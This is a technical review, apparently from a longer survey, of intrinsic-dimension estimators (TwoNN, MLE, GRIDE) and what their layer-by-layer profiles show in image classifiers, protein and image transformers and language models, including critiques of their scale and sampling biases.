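Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each input, it needs only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest.

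Suppose the density of points is uniform out to the second neighbour. The ball of radius r₂ then has exactly one other point inside it, the first neighbour, and that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within r₂/*m* of the center is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is (1/*m*)ᵈ. So the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a power law:

probability that μ > *m* = *m*⁻ᵈ

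The density does not appear in this formula, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios, as long as the density changes little between a point and its second-nearest neighbour.

The power law implies that log μ has an average of 1/*d*. With *n* inputs, the estimate is therefore one over the average log ratio:

d̂ = *n* / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

| Typical ratio r₂/r₁ | Natural logarithm | Estimated dimension |
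| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | 0.0953 | 10.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.0488 | 20.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.00995 | 100.5 |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. A median ratio of 1.10 would give only 7.3 dimensions. The table also shows that the method becomes more sensitive in high dimensions, where moving the second neighbour 4% closer can change the estimate from 20 to 100. If the assumptions hold, the standard error is about *d*/√*n*, or 0.2 for a 20-dimensional layer and 10,000 inputs.

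Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension from the slope of a fitted line instead of the average. They sorted the ratios, plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of ratios up to μ, and fitted a straight line through the origin. They also dropped the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few extreme ones can ruin the fit. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a Swiss roll, it was 2.01 either way.

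### More neighbours and larger scales

An older estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours. It finds the dimension at which the observed distances are most likely, so papers usually call it the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE). For one input,

1/d̂(x) = average of log(rₖ/rᵢ) over i = 1, …, *k* − 1

With *k* = 2 this is the log ratio from TwoNN. The combined estimate depends on whether we average the local estimates or the log ratios. If two inputs have average log ratios of 0.05 and 0.20, their local estimates are 20 and 5, with a mean of 12.5. Averaging the log ratios first gives 0.125, and inverting that gives 8 dimensions. MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that averaging the log ratios first is the consistent method if all inputs share the same dimension.

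Using more neighbours reduces the random error. In theory, going from 2 to 20 makes the standard error about 4.4 times smaller, but the density then has to be uniform out to the twentieth neighbour.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) also generalised TwoNN, in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*. Their method, GRIDE, compares the distances from a point to two neighbours of any rank, usually with one rank twice the other. For high ranks, the dimension *d* can be approximated from volumes. The ball that reaches the 64th neighbour holds twice as many points as the ball that reaches the 32nd, so it has about twice the volume, and the ratio of the radii to the power *d* is about 2. A typical ratio of 1.07 therefore gives a dimension of ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10. The exact estimate requires a short numerical search.

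Changing the ranks changes the scale at which the analyst examines the data. To show why this matters, Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions and added noise to every coordinate. A single number locates a point on the original curve, so they treat 1 as the correct intrinsic dimension.

| Method | Estimate | Width of confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
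| TwoNN, all points | 2.99 | 0.17 |
| TwoNN, a random 1% of the points | 3.54 | 2.00 |
| TwoNN, a random 0.1% of the points | 1.71 | 3.68 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 0.02 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 0.005 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The nearest neighbours are so close together that noise determines their relative positions, and this noise fills all three dimensions. Removing some of the points increases the distance between neighbours but leaves too few points for a precise estimate. GRIDE estimates the dimension at the same scale without discarding any data.

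Narrow intervals can be misleading. The correct value lies well outside the interval around the 1.56 estimate, because the interval accounts only for sampling error and not for the choice of scale. The final estimate of 1.00 is also less convincing than it looks, because estimates in the same study for evenly filled cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions also fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to cover much of the data.

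A better sign is an estimate that stays constant over a range of scales. Facco and colleagues looked for such a plateau by running TwoNN on smaller and smaller subsamples. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, they found a plateau at 13.4 dimensions with subsamples of 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attributed to noise.

In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) choose the scale automatically. Noise inflates the estimate at small scales, and curvature can inflate it at large ones. Their method grows the neighbourhood around each point until a statistical test rejects uniform density, then estimates the dimension from all the neighbourhoods together. The test uses volumes, which depend on the dimension, so the method starts from the TwoNN estimate and repeats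 both steps until the estimate converges. They warn that a dimension reported without its scale can be misleading.

### Assumptions and remaining problems

TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all assume that density is uniform out to the farthest neighbour they use, that noise is small at that distance, and that samples are independent. The samples are never strictly independent, because nearby inputs share neighbours and therefore distances. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work found removing shared neighbours hardly changes the estimates. The violation is more serious when the inputs themselves are related, such as many frames from one video or many tokens from one text.

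Unlike mutual information, the dimension of a layer is finite even in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Because the density cancels out of the ratio, these methods don't require estimating a density or an entropy, and they need no bins, added noise or labels. The number of units matters little in itself, since a sheet in a 4,096-dimensional space is about as easy to measure as the same sheet in three dimensions.

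Nearest-neighbour estimators still suffer from the curse of dimensionality, but its severity depends on the layer's intrinsic dimension d instead of its width. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as many inputs, which is 4 times as many when d = 2 and about a million times as many when d = 20. With any realistic sample, neighbours in a layer with d = 20 are far apart, and the density is unlikely to be uniform over that distance.

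The result is usually an underestimate. In simulations by Schulte and Rügamer, TwoNN and MLE estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased. Researchers therefore often call the estimates lower bounds. This is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee of the kind McAllester and Stratos studied for mutual information, because noise can push an estimate above the true dimension, as it did for the spiral.

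### The hump in image classifiers

The best-known profile comes from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They applied TwoNN to image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks trained on ImageNet. The estimate rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output, a shape that later papers call a hunchback.

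Across the classifiers, the last hidden layer had an estimated dimension of 13 to 24, and networks with lower values tended to be more accurate on test images. According to the summary in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), the last layer's dimension fell steadily during training while test accuracy rose. With noisy labels, it fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted.

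Ansuini and colleagues did not find these results when they used PCA, when the networks were untrained, or when the training labels were random. So the profile comes from ordinary training, and a linear method misses it. The correlation with accuracy across architectures does not show that reducing a network's dimension would make it more accurate, because the architectures differ in many other ways.

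*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tracked the hump as it formed in a 152-layer ResNet, using TwoNN and GRIDE. Before training, the dimension fell across the layers, from 45 after the first convolution to 18. The hump appeared within the first 8 to 13 epochs. As training continued, the dimension kept falling in the layers towards the output but stayed stable in roughly the first 10 to 30 layers.

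One proposed explanation for the rise in dimension is that early layers remove differences in brightness and contrast. If these differences dominate the distances between images, many other directions add little to the estimated dimension until the differences are removed. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) tested parts of this idea in *Prune and distill*. From the first layer on, single units in a trained VGG-16 network carried far less information about brightness than those in an untrained network. In the trained network, information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer and then dropped sharply.

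They also estimated the dimension of neural recordings from four areas of rat visual cortex, where earlier work had found a similar loss of brightness and contrast information. The dimension rose from the first area to the third and fell in the fourth, and the areas ranked in the same order for any number of neurons. This fits the proposal, but four areas give only a short profile. The 380 stimuli were also far from independent samples, because they were 38 views of each of 10 objects. Nobody tested whether removing brightness alone raised the dimension.

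*Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) compared networks trained on natural and medical images and found that intrinsic dimension peaked earlier in those trained on medical images. Across all its datasets and models, the height of the peak correlated strongly with the intrinsic dimension of the raw images. A higher peak may therefore reflect more varied images rather than a different way of processing them, which makes profiles from different datasets hard to compare.

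In a variational autoencoder, the designer sets the width of the narrowest layer, the bottleneck. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites work in which the profile changed shape once the bottleneck's width exceeded the dimension of the data. This suggests that the estimates respond to a limit researchers know in advance.

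### Protein and image transformers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* measured TwoNN profiles in two families of transformers trained without labels. ESM-2 predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT predicts the next pixel color in an image. The study used 25,299 proteins and 90,000 ImageNet images and averaged over positions to get one vector per input.

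| Model | Parameters | First peak | Lowest value after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | 35 million | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| iGPT medium | 455 million | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT large | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 |

In the protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, settled into a long plateau, and then climbed back to about its value at the input. This late rise makes sense for a model that has to reproduce missing parts of its input, whereas a classifier only has to output a class. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak near the end. The small one had a single hump much like an image classifier's, peaking at about 25.

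The plateau seems more meaningful than the peak. The peak grew with model size, but the plateau stayed at 5 to 7 across layer widths from 480 to 2,560 units. The plateau also roughly agreed with the values of 6 to 12 that Facco and others had obtained by comparing protein sequences without a neural network.

Around the peak in the protein models' intrinsic dimension, consecutive layers shared only about half of each protein's nearest neighbours. On the plateau, they shared over 90% in the larger models. In iGPT, this neighbour overlap rose more gradually, from about 70% to 90%. So in these models, the layers where the dimension changed most also rearranged the inputs most.

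In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the peak appeared within the first 10,000 training steps, and most of the compression on the plateau came later, between steps 10,000 and 30,000. In the same study, the low-dimensional layers after the first peak were best for finding distantly related proteins and for grouping images by class. Someone without labels could therefore use the dip in the profile to choose a layer, at least in these two model families.

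### Language models

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured six language models on Wikipedia passages. Mabrok recorded the state at every token position, about 1,800 vectors per layer, and excluded the embedding layer when looking for the peak.

| Model | Units per layer | TwoNN peak | MLE peak | MLE, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
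| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

All six profiles rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Mabrok emphasises how similar the TwoNN peaks are, at 19 to 22, despite large differences in width and model size.

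Some of that agreement may be an artifact of the sample. With only 1,800 points, estimators tend to greatly underestimate high dimensions, so layers with different true dimensions could get similar estimates. The vectors also come from neighbouring tokens in the same passages, so they are not independent samples, as the estimators assume. The two estimators agree much better on the shape of the profile than on its height, with MLE's peaks 20% to 39% higher than TwoNN's. A study with one vector per text and several sample sizes would show how much of the agreement remains.

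Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem of related tokens by taking only the last token of each prompt. Across their 28 models, most estimates of intrinsic dimension lay between 5 and 37, in layers of 768 to 4,096 units. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions. They also converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a prediction, to see where in the network the prediction settled.

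The hump in the feed-forward outputs appeared only when a model's accuracy rose clearly above the baseline. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, Joshi and colleagues found a sharp peak, and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. On science and mathematics questions the profile was flatter, but accuracy still rose most sharply after the peak. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the last layer. Joshi and colleagues describe these results as correlations, and the fact that accuracy rose after the peak is only weak evidence of causation.

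Their results do not support using last-layer dimension to predict accuracy in language models. Within the Llama family, lower dimension went with higher accuracy, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot between datasets. The relationship disappeared among all models that beat the baseline. The link that Ansuini and colleagues found may therefore be specific to image classifiers, or to comparisons in which every network has learned the same task.

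Cheng and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension peaks across the layers of language models, and they interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction. Not every measure of dimension shows this peak, however. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derived a different measure by applying the TwoNN idea to a cloud of Gaussian points with a different spread in each direction. This measure decreased through the layers of BERT and of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Hadfield's numerical tests, TwoNN underestimated the known dimension of synthetic data.

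Schulte and Rügamer estimated intrinsic dimension in three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They used the last token's representation and averaged GRIDE estimates over six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in all three models, mainly in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer present this rise as a problem for the method, because they prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in most standard networks.

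## Whether the estimates track the true dimension

Most studies have interpreted the rise in estimated intrinsic dimension across early layers as a real increase in the number of directions. If Schulte and Rügamer are right, the rise does not reflect such an increase, and the published profiles need a different explanation.

### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The argument depends on a limit on how much a layer can stretch the distance between two points. A function is *Lipschitz* if there is a constant K such that two outputs are never more than K times as far apart as their inputs. Multiplying by 3 is Lipschitz with K = 3. The square root is not Lipschitz, because it stretches distances by a factor that grows without limit as the inputs approach zero. For example, it maps 0.0001 to 0.01, which is 100 times as far from zero.

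Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalisation layers are Lipschitz. Chaining such layers or adding residual connections gives a map that is also Lipschitz.

Self-attention also needs bounded inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the standard version is not Lipschitz without them. For example, a token whose vector is zero attends equally to all tokens. A slight change to its vector shifts its attention, and the effect on the output grows with the spread of the other tokens' vectors. A finite K exists for bounded inputs, although *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on K grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Most transformers normalise each vector just before attention, which keeps it bounded, so the condition seems easy to meet in practice.

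The proof compares the probability P(x, r) that a random representation lies within distance r of a point x, before and after the layer:

1. The layer sends every point within r of x to a point within Kr of the output y.
2. The ball of radius Kr around y therefore has at least as much probability as the original ball, so P′(y, Kr) ≥ P(x, r), where P′ is the probability after the layer.
3. Take logarithms and divide by log(Kr), which is negative for small r and so reverses the inequality: log P′(y, Kr) / log(Kr) ≤ log P(x, r) / log(Kr).
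4. As r shrinks to zero, log K becomes negligible next to log r. The left side approaches the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side approaches the dimension before it.

The pointwise dimension can therefore fall or stay the same but cannot rise. Schulte and Rügamer show the same for the *Hausdorff dimension*, which describes a whole set by how efficiently smaller and smaller pieces can cover it.

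They also consider that each class of images may lie on its own surface. The theorem would then apply to each surface, but their estimates for a ResNet-34 rose even within single ImageNet classes.

Some layers are not Lipschitz because they switch abruptly between rules, for example by sending each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Even for these layers, a rise in the estimated dimension is unlikely to reflect a rise in the true dimension. A layer that is Lipschitz within each of finitely many regions still cannot raise the Hausdorff dimension, because a finite union of sets has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member.

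A more important limitation is that the theorem requires each representation to depend only on the one before it. This is true of a convolutional network's full activations, but not of a single token's vector in a transformer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a real rise in dimension for the summary token that Schulte and Rügamer measured in vision transformers. That token's vector is initially the same for every image, so its dimension starts at zero and can rise once attention brings in information from the image.

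### A rising estimate with a constant dimension

Estimates that are only lower bounds can still be used to compare layers if their bias is about the same in every layer. In convolutional networks the bias must differ between layers, because the estimates rise while the true dimension stays level or falls.

The estimated dimension can change between layers even when the true dimension does not. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Neighbours are typically about 0.001 apart, much more than the strip's width, so the TwoNN estimate is near 1. If the next layer stretches the strip into a square, the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 in both layers.

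In the second example, the layer maps a number *t* to the closed curve from earlier, with coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t* and so on. If the sample of random values of *t* is fixed, adding frequencies makes all pairs of points nearly equally far apart, and the estimate grows without limit even though the curve's true dimension is 1.

A rise in the estimated dimension alone doesn't show which of these is happening. The proposed explanation for image classifiers, that they remove differences in brightness and contrast, resembles the first example. It would make the rise compatible with the theorem, but the true dimension would still not have increased.

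*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* corrects the estimates' bias at high dimensions by comparing the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated data of known dimension. In four convolutional networks, the corrected estimates still rose and then fell across the layers, with peaks of 115 to 248. A second version, which also required the average angle to match the simulations, gave only 17 to 37 at the same layers. The estimated height of the peak therefore depends heavily on the calibration.

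### Token data have a true dimension of zero

The theorem isn't needed for language models. A model's vocabulary is finite, so one could list every possible prompt in order of length. One could therefore also list the possible last-token vectors at any layer, and any set of points that can be listed has dimension zero.

The pointwise definition also gives a dimension of zero. Suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a million. Every ball around its representation, however small, has at least that probability. Using base-10 logarithms, log P(x, r) / log r is then at most 6/12 = 0.5 when r is 10⁻¹² and at most 6/60 = 0.1 when r is 10⁻⁶⁰, and it approaches zero as r shrinks. The true profile is therefore zero at every layer, while published estimates for language models mostly lie between 5 and 40.

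Image files also have finitely many possible values, so the same argument seems to give them a dimension of zero. Schulte and Rügamer argue that images are digital approximations of something continuous, because we can imagine the light in a scene changing smoothly, whereas nothing lies between two words. I find this reasonable, but it is a choice about what the data represent rather than a property of the files.

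### What drives the curves

To find out what the estimators respond to, Schulte and Rügamer measured the distances from each prompt's representation to its nearest neighbours, up to the 64th, in the same three language models. The distances grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1.

The estimators use only the ratios between an input's distances to its neighbours. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.1, the estimated dimension is 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances lowers their ratio from 1.1 to 1.05 and raises the estimate to 20.5. Doubling both distances changes neither the ratio nor the estimate. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew by a slightly larger factor than the distances to nearer ones, so the estimates fell a little.

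They then looked for the cause of this pattern:

| Candidate | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Ambient dimension | It stays at 4,096 in all three language models, so it cannot explain a change between layers. In simulated data with a true dimension of 50, changing the ambient dimension hardly affected the estimates. |
| Cosine similarity between prompts | It stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia, apart from the last layer. |
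| Length of the representations | It grew with depth in a pattern much like that of the neighbour distances. |

They reject the first two candidates and consider growing length a likely cause. But length alone cannot explain the rise, because doubling the length of every vector doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios unchanged. The growth must also change the shape of the cloud. In their convolutional networks, the representations tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose in the early layers.

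### Spectral entropy

Schulte and Rügamer found a closer match in how evenly the variance is spread over directions. The calculation starts from a layer's centered activation matrix Z and the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which are proportional to the variances along its principal components. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the *spectral entropy* (or von Neumann entropy) is

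S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy S gives an effective number of directions. If four directions each have 25% of the variance, S is ln 4 and the effective number is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, S is 0.17 and the effective number is 1.18. Skean and colleagues use a family of such entropies to compare layers.

In the three language models, spectral entropy rose sharply in the early layers and fell later, much like the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also found similar curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and suggest that dimension estimates reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions. The stretched strip is consistent with this, since its effective number of directions rises from about 1 to 2 along with the estimate.

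The evidence is that two plots have similar shapes, though, and they show different quantities. For the curve with 100 coordinates from cos *t* to sin 50*t*, the effective number of directions is 100, but the TwoNN estimate falls to 1 when the sample is large enough. The result also conflicts, for unexplained reasons, with that of Ansuini and colleagues, who did not find the hump when they counted principal components. That count and spectral entropy both depend only on the eigenvalues, so the match may depend on how one summarises them.

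Across models, the two quantities can also relate to quality in opposite ways. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) studied 33 image models trained without labels. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. But an older method, RankMe, gives higher scores to models with a *higher* effective rank, which is closely related to the effective number above. A higher effective rank also often goes with better accuracy. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two measures may indicate curvature, as in the curve example.

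Spectral entropy also has sampling problems. With *n* inputs it cannot exceed ln(*n* − 1), because *n* centered points span at most *n* − 1 directions. A related measure, the participation ratio, has the same formula as the effective number of directions used earlier to explain CKA's bias. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that the participation ratio is strongly biased in small samples, and they derive a correction. Spectral entropy is easier to interpret than a dimension estimate, but comparing its values still requires equal sample sizes.

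### How far the parallel with mutual information goes

The dispute over intrinsic dimension resembles the earlier one over mutual information:

| | Mutual information with the input | Intrinsic dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact value with depth | Cannot rise | Cannot rise |
| When the exact value is trivial | Infinite or constant in typical deterministic networks | Zero at every layer for token data |
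| What sets the scale of the estimate | Bin width or added noise | Sample size and choice of neighbours |
| What the estimate responds to | Clustering | Ratios of neighbour distances |

In both cases, researchers estimated a quantity that cannot increase from layer to layer, and got curves that reflected the geometry of the representations at some finite scale. Both monotonicity results have the same exception for a single token.

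*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating mutual information with the input of a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile". That criticism would be too strong for intrinsic dimension, because the exact dimension of continuous data can be informative. For almost all weights, a layer with three tanh units has infinite mutual information with a continuous input, but its intrinsic dimension is at most 3. If the input is 20-dimensional, the layer has reduced the true dimension, and a good estimator should detect this.

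As the bins get finer, a mutual information estimate for such a network approaches a value that is uninformative about the layer, whereas TwoNN approaches the actual dimension of a smooth surface as it gets more inputs from that surface. The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For text, TwoNN's limit is zero, so it behaves much more like the mutual information estimate.

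Neighbour methods also adjust to the size of the cloud. Multiplying all activations by 10 can change a binned estimate if the bins stay fixed, but it doesn't change the TwoNN estimate. A rise in estimated dimension therefore requires a change in the cloud's shape, not just its size.

Goldfeld and colleagues still consider binned estimates a way to track clustering with little computation. Dimension estimates may likewise be useful if researchers describe them as measures of geometry at a particular scale.

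### Dimension at a stated scale

Some researchers define dimension without taking the limit r → 0 at all. *Scale-local dimensions of strange attractors* treats dimension as a function of scale, which for the probability P(x, r) amounts to

d(x, r) = slope of log P(x, r) against log r, at radius r

*Correlation Analysis With Scale-local Entropy Measures* gives the example of a planet, whose correct dimension depends on the scale at which it is observed. To the naked eye it is a point, with dimension zero, and from orbit it is a three-dimensional body. At the atomic scale it consists of separate points, so its dimension is zero again.

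Under this definition, a rise in dimension across layers can be real. At a radius r of 0.01, the strip of width 0.0001 has dimension 1, and the square it becomes has dimension 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because log K is no longer negligible when r is fixed. The definition also gives text representations a nonzero dimension.

Di Noia and colleagues defend this view by arguing that dimension depends on scale in almost all real data, as it did for the noisy spiral. They acknowledge that experts in the field have to decide what counts as noise.

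The scale, meaning the size of the neighbourhoods used to estimate dimension, can change a study's conclusion. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports strong correlations between estimated dimension and generalisation when the neighbourhoods are small. With larger neighbourhoods, the correlations weakened and sometimes changed sign, and two other estimators gave the same pattern. So the estimates carry information, but a correlation is hard to interpret if the scale isn't reported.

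Stating the scale of an estimate is not always enough. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. In the exact solution, the numbers sit at perfectly symmetric points, so the ratio of the first two neighbour distances is the same everywhere and TwoNN is undefined. Adding noise produced an estimate, but the estimate grew in inverse proportion to the noise over a thirtyfold range. With the same noise added, a torus (the surface of a doughnut) gave a stable estimate near 2. In one trained network with 47 numbers, TwoNN gave a dimension of 68 for a layer with only 64 units.

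These data are unusually regular, but they show why a plateau matters. An estimate that changes with every change in scale reflects the choice of scale more than the representation. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses a better procedure. It varies the GRIDE scale from 1 to 4,096 for each model, training checkpoint and layer, and chooses a range where the estimate is stable.

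Researchers can also test the estimator on data whose dimension is known. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) did this with 500 noisy points on spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions, matching the sample size and number of units in its own experiments. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, giving 18.7 when the true value was 1. The study therefore drew no conclusions from its dimension estimates. This check takes little compute, and more studies should probably run it before interpreting a profile.

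### When the vocabulary sets the estimate

In language models, the number of different words in the data can also determine which scale the estimator measures. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared texts ending in nouns with texts ending in prepositions, using 10,000 samples and Qwen3-8B. The estimated dimension was much higher for nouns at nearly every layer. This difference alone doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings, because the number of different words could also affect it.

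But the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When both sets had 25 words with 400 samples each, the result reversed, and prepositions had the higher dimension.

To isolate the effect, Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each. Each sample was a Wikipedia passage cut off after a noun, and they recorded that noun's vector at every layer. The datasets ranged from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 different nouns in one context each.

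Here GRIDE compares the distances to the (*k*/2)-th and *k*-th neighbours. Representations of the same word tend to cluster together, so it matters whether these neighbours still belong to the same word. With N samples divided equally among *n* words, each word has *m* = N/*n* samples. For *k* = 128 and N = 10,000:

| Different nouns | Samples per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
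| 25 | 400 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same noun | Must be another noun |
| 500 | 20 | Must be another noun | Must be another noun |

In the first row, the estimate describes how one word's representation varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. In the last row it describes how different words are arranged, the global regime. The transition begins when *k* equals *m*, or at

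*n* = N/*k*

different words, which is about 78 in this example. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted the transition at all six scales tested, from 16 to 512 neighbours. It also held in all eight language models, with MLE instead of GRIDE, and with a mixture of word types.

Datasets with fewer words had higher estimates below the transition and lower estimates above it, until the values levelled off. The original comparison between nouns and prepositions probably mixed the two regimes. On average there were about 4 samples per noun and over 230 per preposition, so with *k* = 128 the noun estimate was global and the preposition estimate mostly local.

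Comparisons between datasets are most reliable when both are in the same regime and have the same number of words and samples per word. Vocabulary still affects the estimate within a regime, except where the values have levelled off, so matching the regime alone isn't enough. Any comparison between languages, subjects or word classes that ignores this could reflect differences in vocabulary.

Comparisons between layers are safer, since every layer processes the same texts. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and at most scales and vocabulary sizes, so vocabulary alone does not explain it. But near the transition, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the clusters loosening. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a sample's closest neighbours shared its last word, but in the most diverse datasets this share fell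 to between 20% and 40% by the final layer. The estimator can therefore move from one regime to the other within a single profile, even with the same data and settings. Plotting the share of same-word neighbours at each layer would reveal this.

The formula covers only repeated last words. Texts can also cluster by topic or style, and Osman and colleagues expect such clustering to have similar but less predictable effects. They also tested only English Wikipedia text and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

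## Using the three measures together on one network

Researchers can compare a peak in estimated dimension with probe results and similarity scores from the same layers, because the peak alone does not show what a layer does. Cheng and colleagues did this for five language models. Later studies have extended the approach to particular sentence structures and to models before and after fine-tuning.

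### A mid-layer peak in five language models

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers of 4,096 units. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture called the Pile) and split each collection's passages into five groups of 10,000. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and estimated its intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, at a scale where the estimate was stable.

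In every model the estimate rose to a peak and fell again. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually lower peak appeared near the output. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models retested.

The peak seems to depend on both training and meaningful text. It was absent before training, and it grew across Pythia's published training checkpoints. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into passages, the estimate stayed low throughout the network. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so ordinary and shuffled passages end in about the same variety of words, and the vocabulary effect that Osman and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the difference. The scale sometimes differed between the two kinds of text. For Llama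 on Wikipedia, it was 64 for ordinary passages and 16 for shuffled ones. But for OPT and Pythia on novels, the scale was the same for both, and the peak was still clearly higher for ordinary text.

They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units at every depth:

| What the probe had to detect | Accuracy across layers |
| --- | --- |
| The sentence's length | Fell with depth, sharply from about the start of the peak |
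| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contained | Fell early, then partly recovered after the peak |
| Two neighbouring words in swapped order | Reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak |
| Two clauses in swapped order | Same |
| A noun or verb replaced by a random one | Same |

Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

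In most of the models the peak covers more than a third of the network, so accuracy could easily level off there by coincidence. OPT is more convincing because its peak came about ten layers later and its probe accuracies levelled off later too. The result is a little weaker because Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks on which accuracy was near perfect at every layer, and two more because the results were hard to interpret.

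To compare layers, they mainly used *information imbalance*. For each input, the analyst finds its nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks, from closest to farthest, in layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) × sum of these ranks over all N inputs

With 10,000 inputs and an average rank of 500, Δ is 0.1. A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that A doesn't help predict neighbours in B. Unlike CKA, Δ can change when A and B are swapped. For example, if B keeps only one of A's two coordinates, A predicts B's neighbours much better than B predicts A's.

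Around the dimension peak, a layer's neighbours predicted neighbours in the first layer especially poorly. The peak layers of different models predicted one another well, with Δ below 0.1 in many pairs. OPT and Pythia, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models better than those models predicted them. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched well, so a high dimension is not necessary for a match. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, but RSA and neighbour overlap produced no pattern that Cheng and colleagues could interpret. The agreement between models is therefore less secure than the probe results.

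### Which findings depend on the dimension estimate

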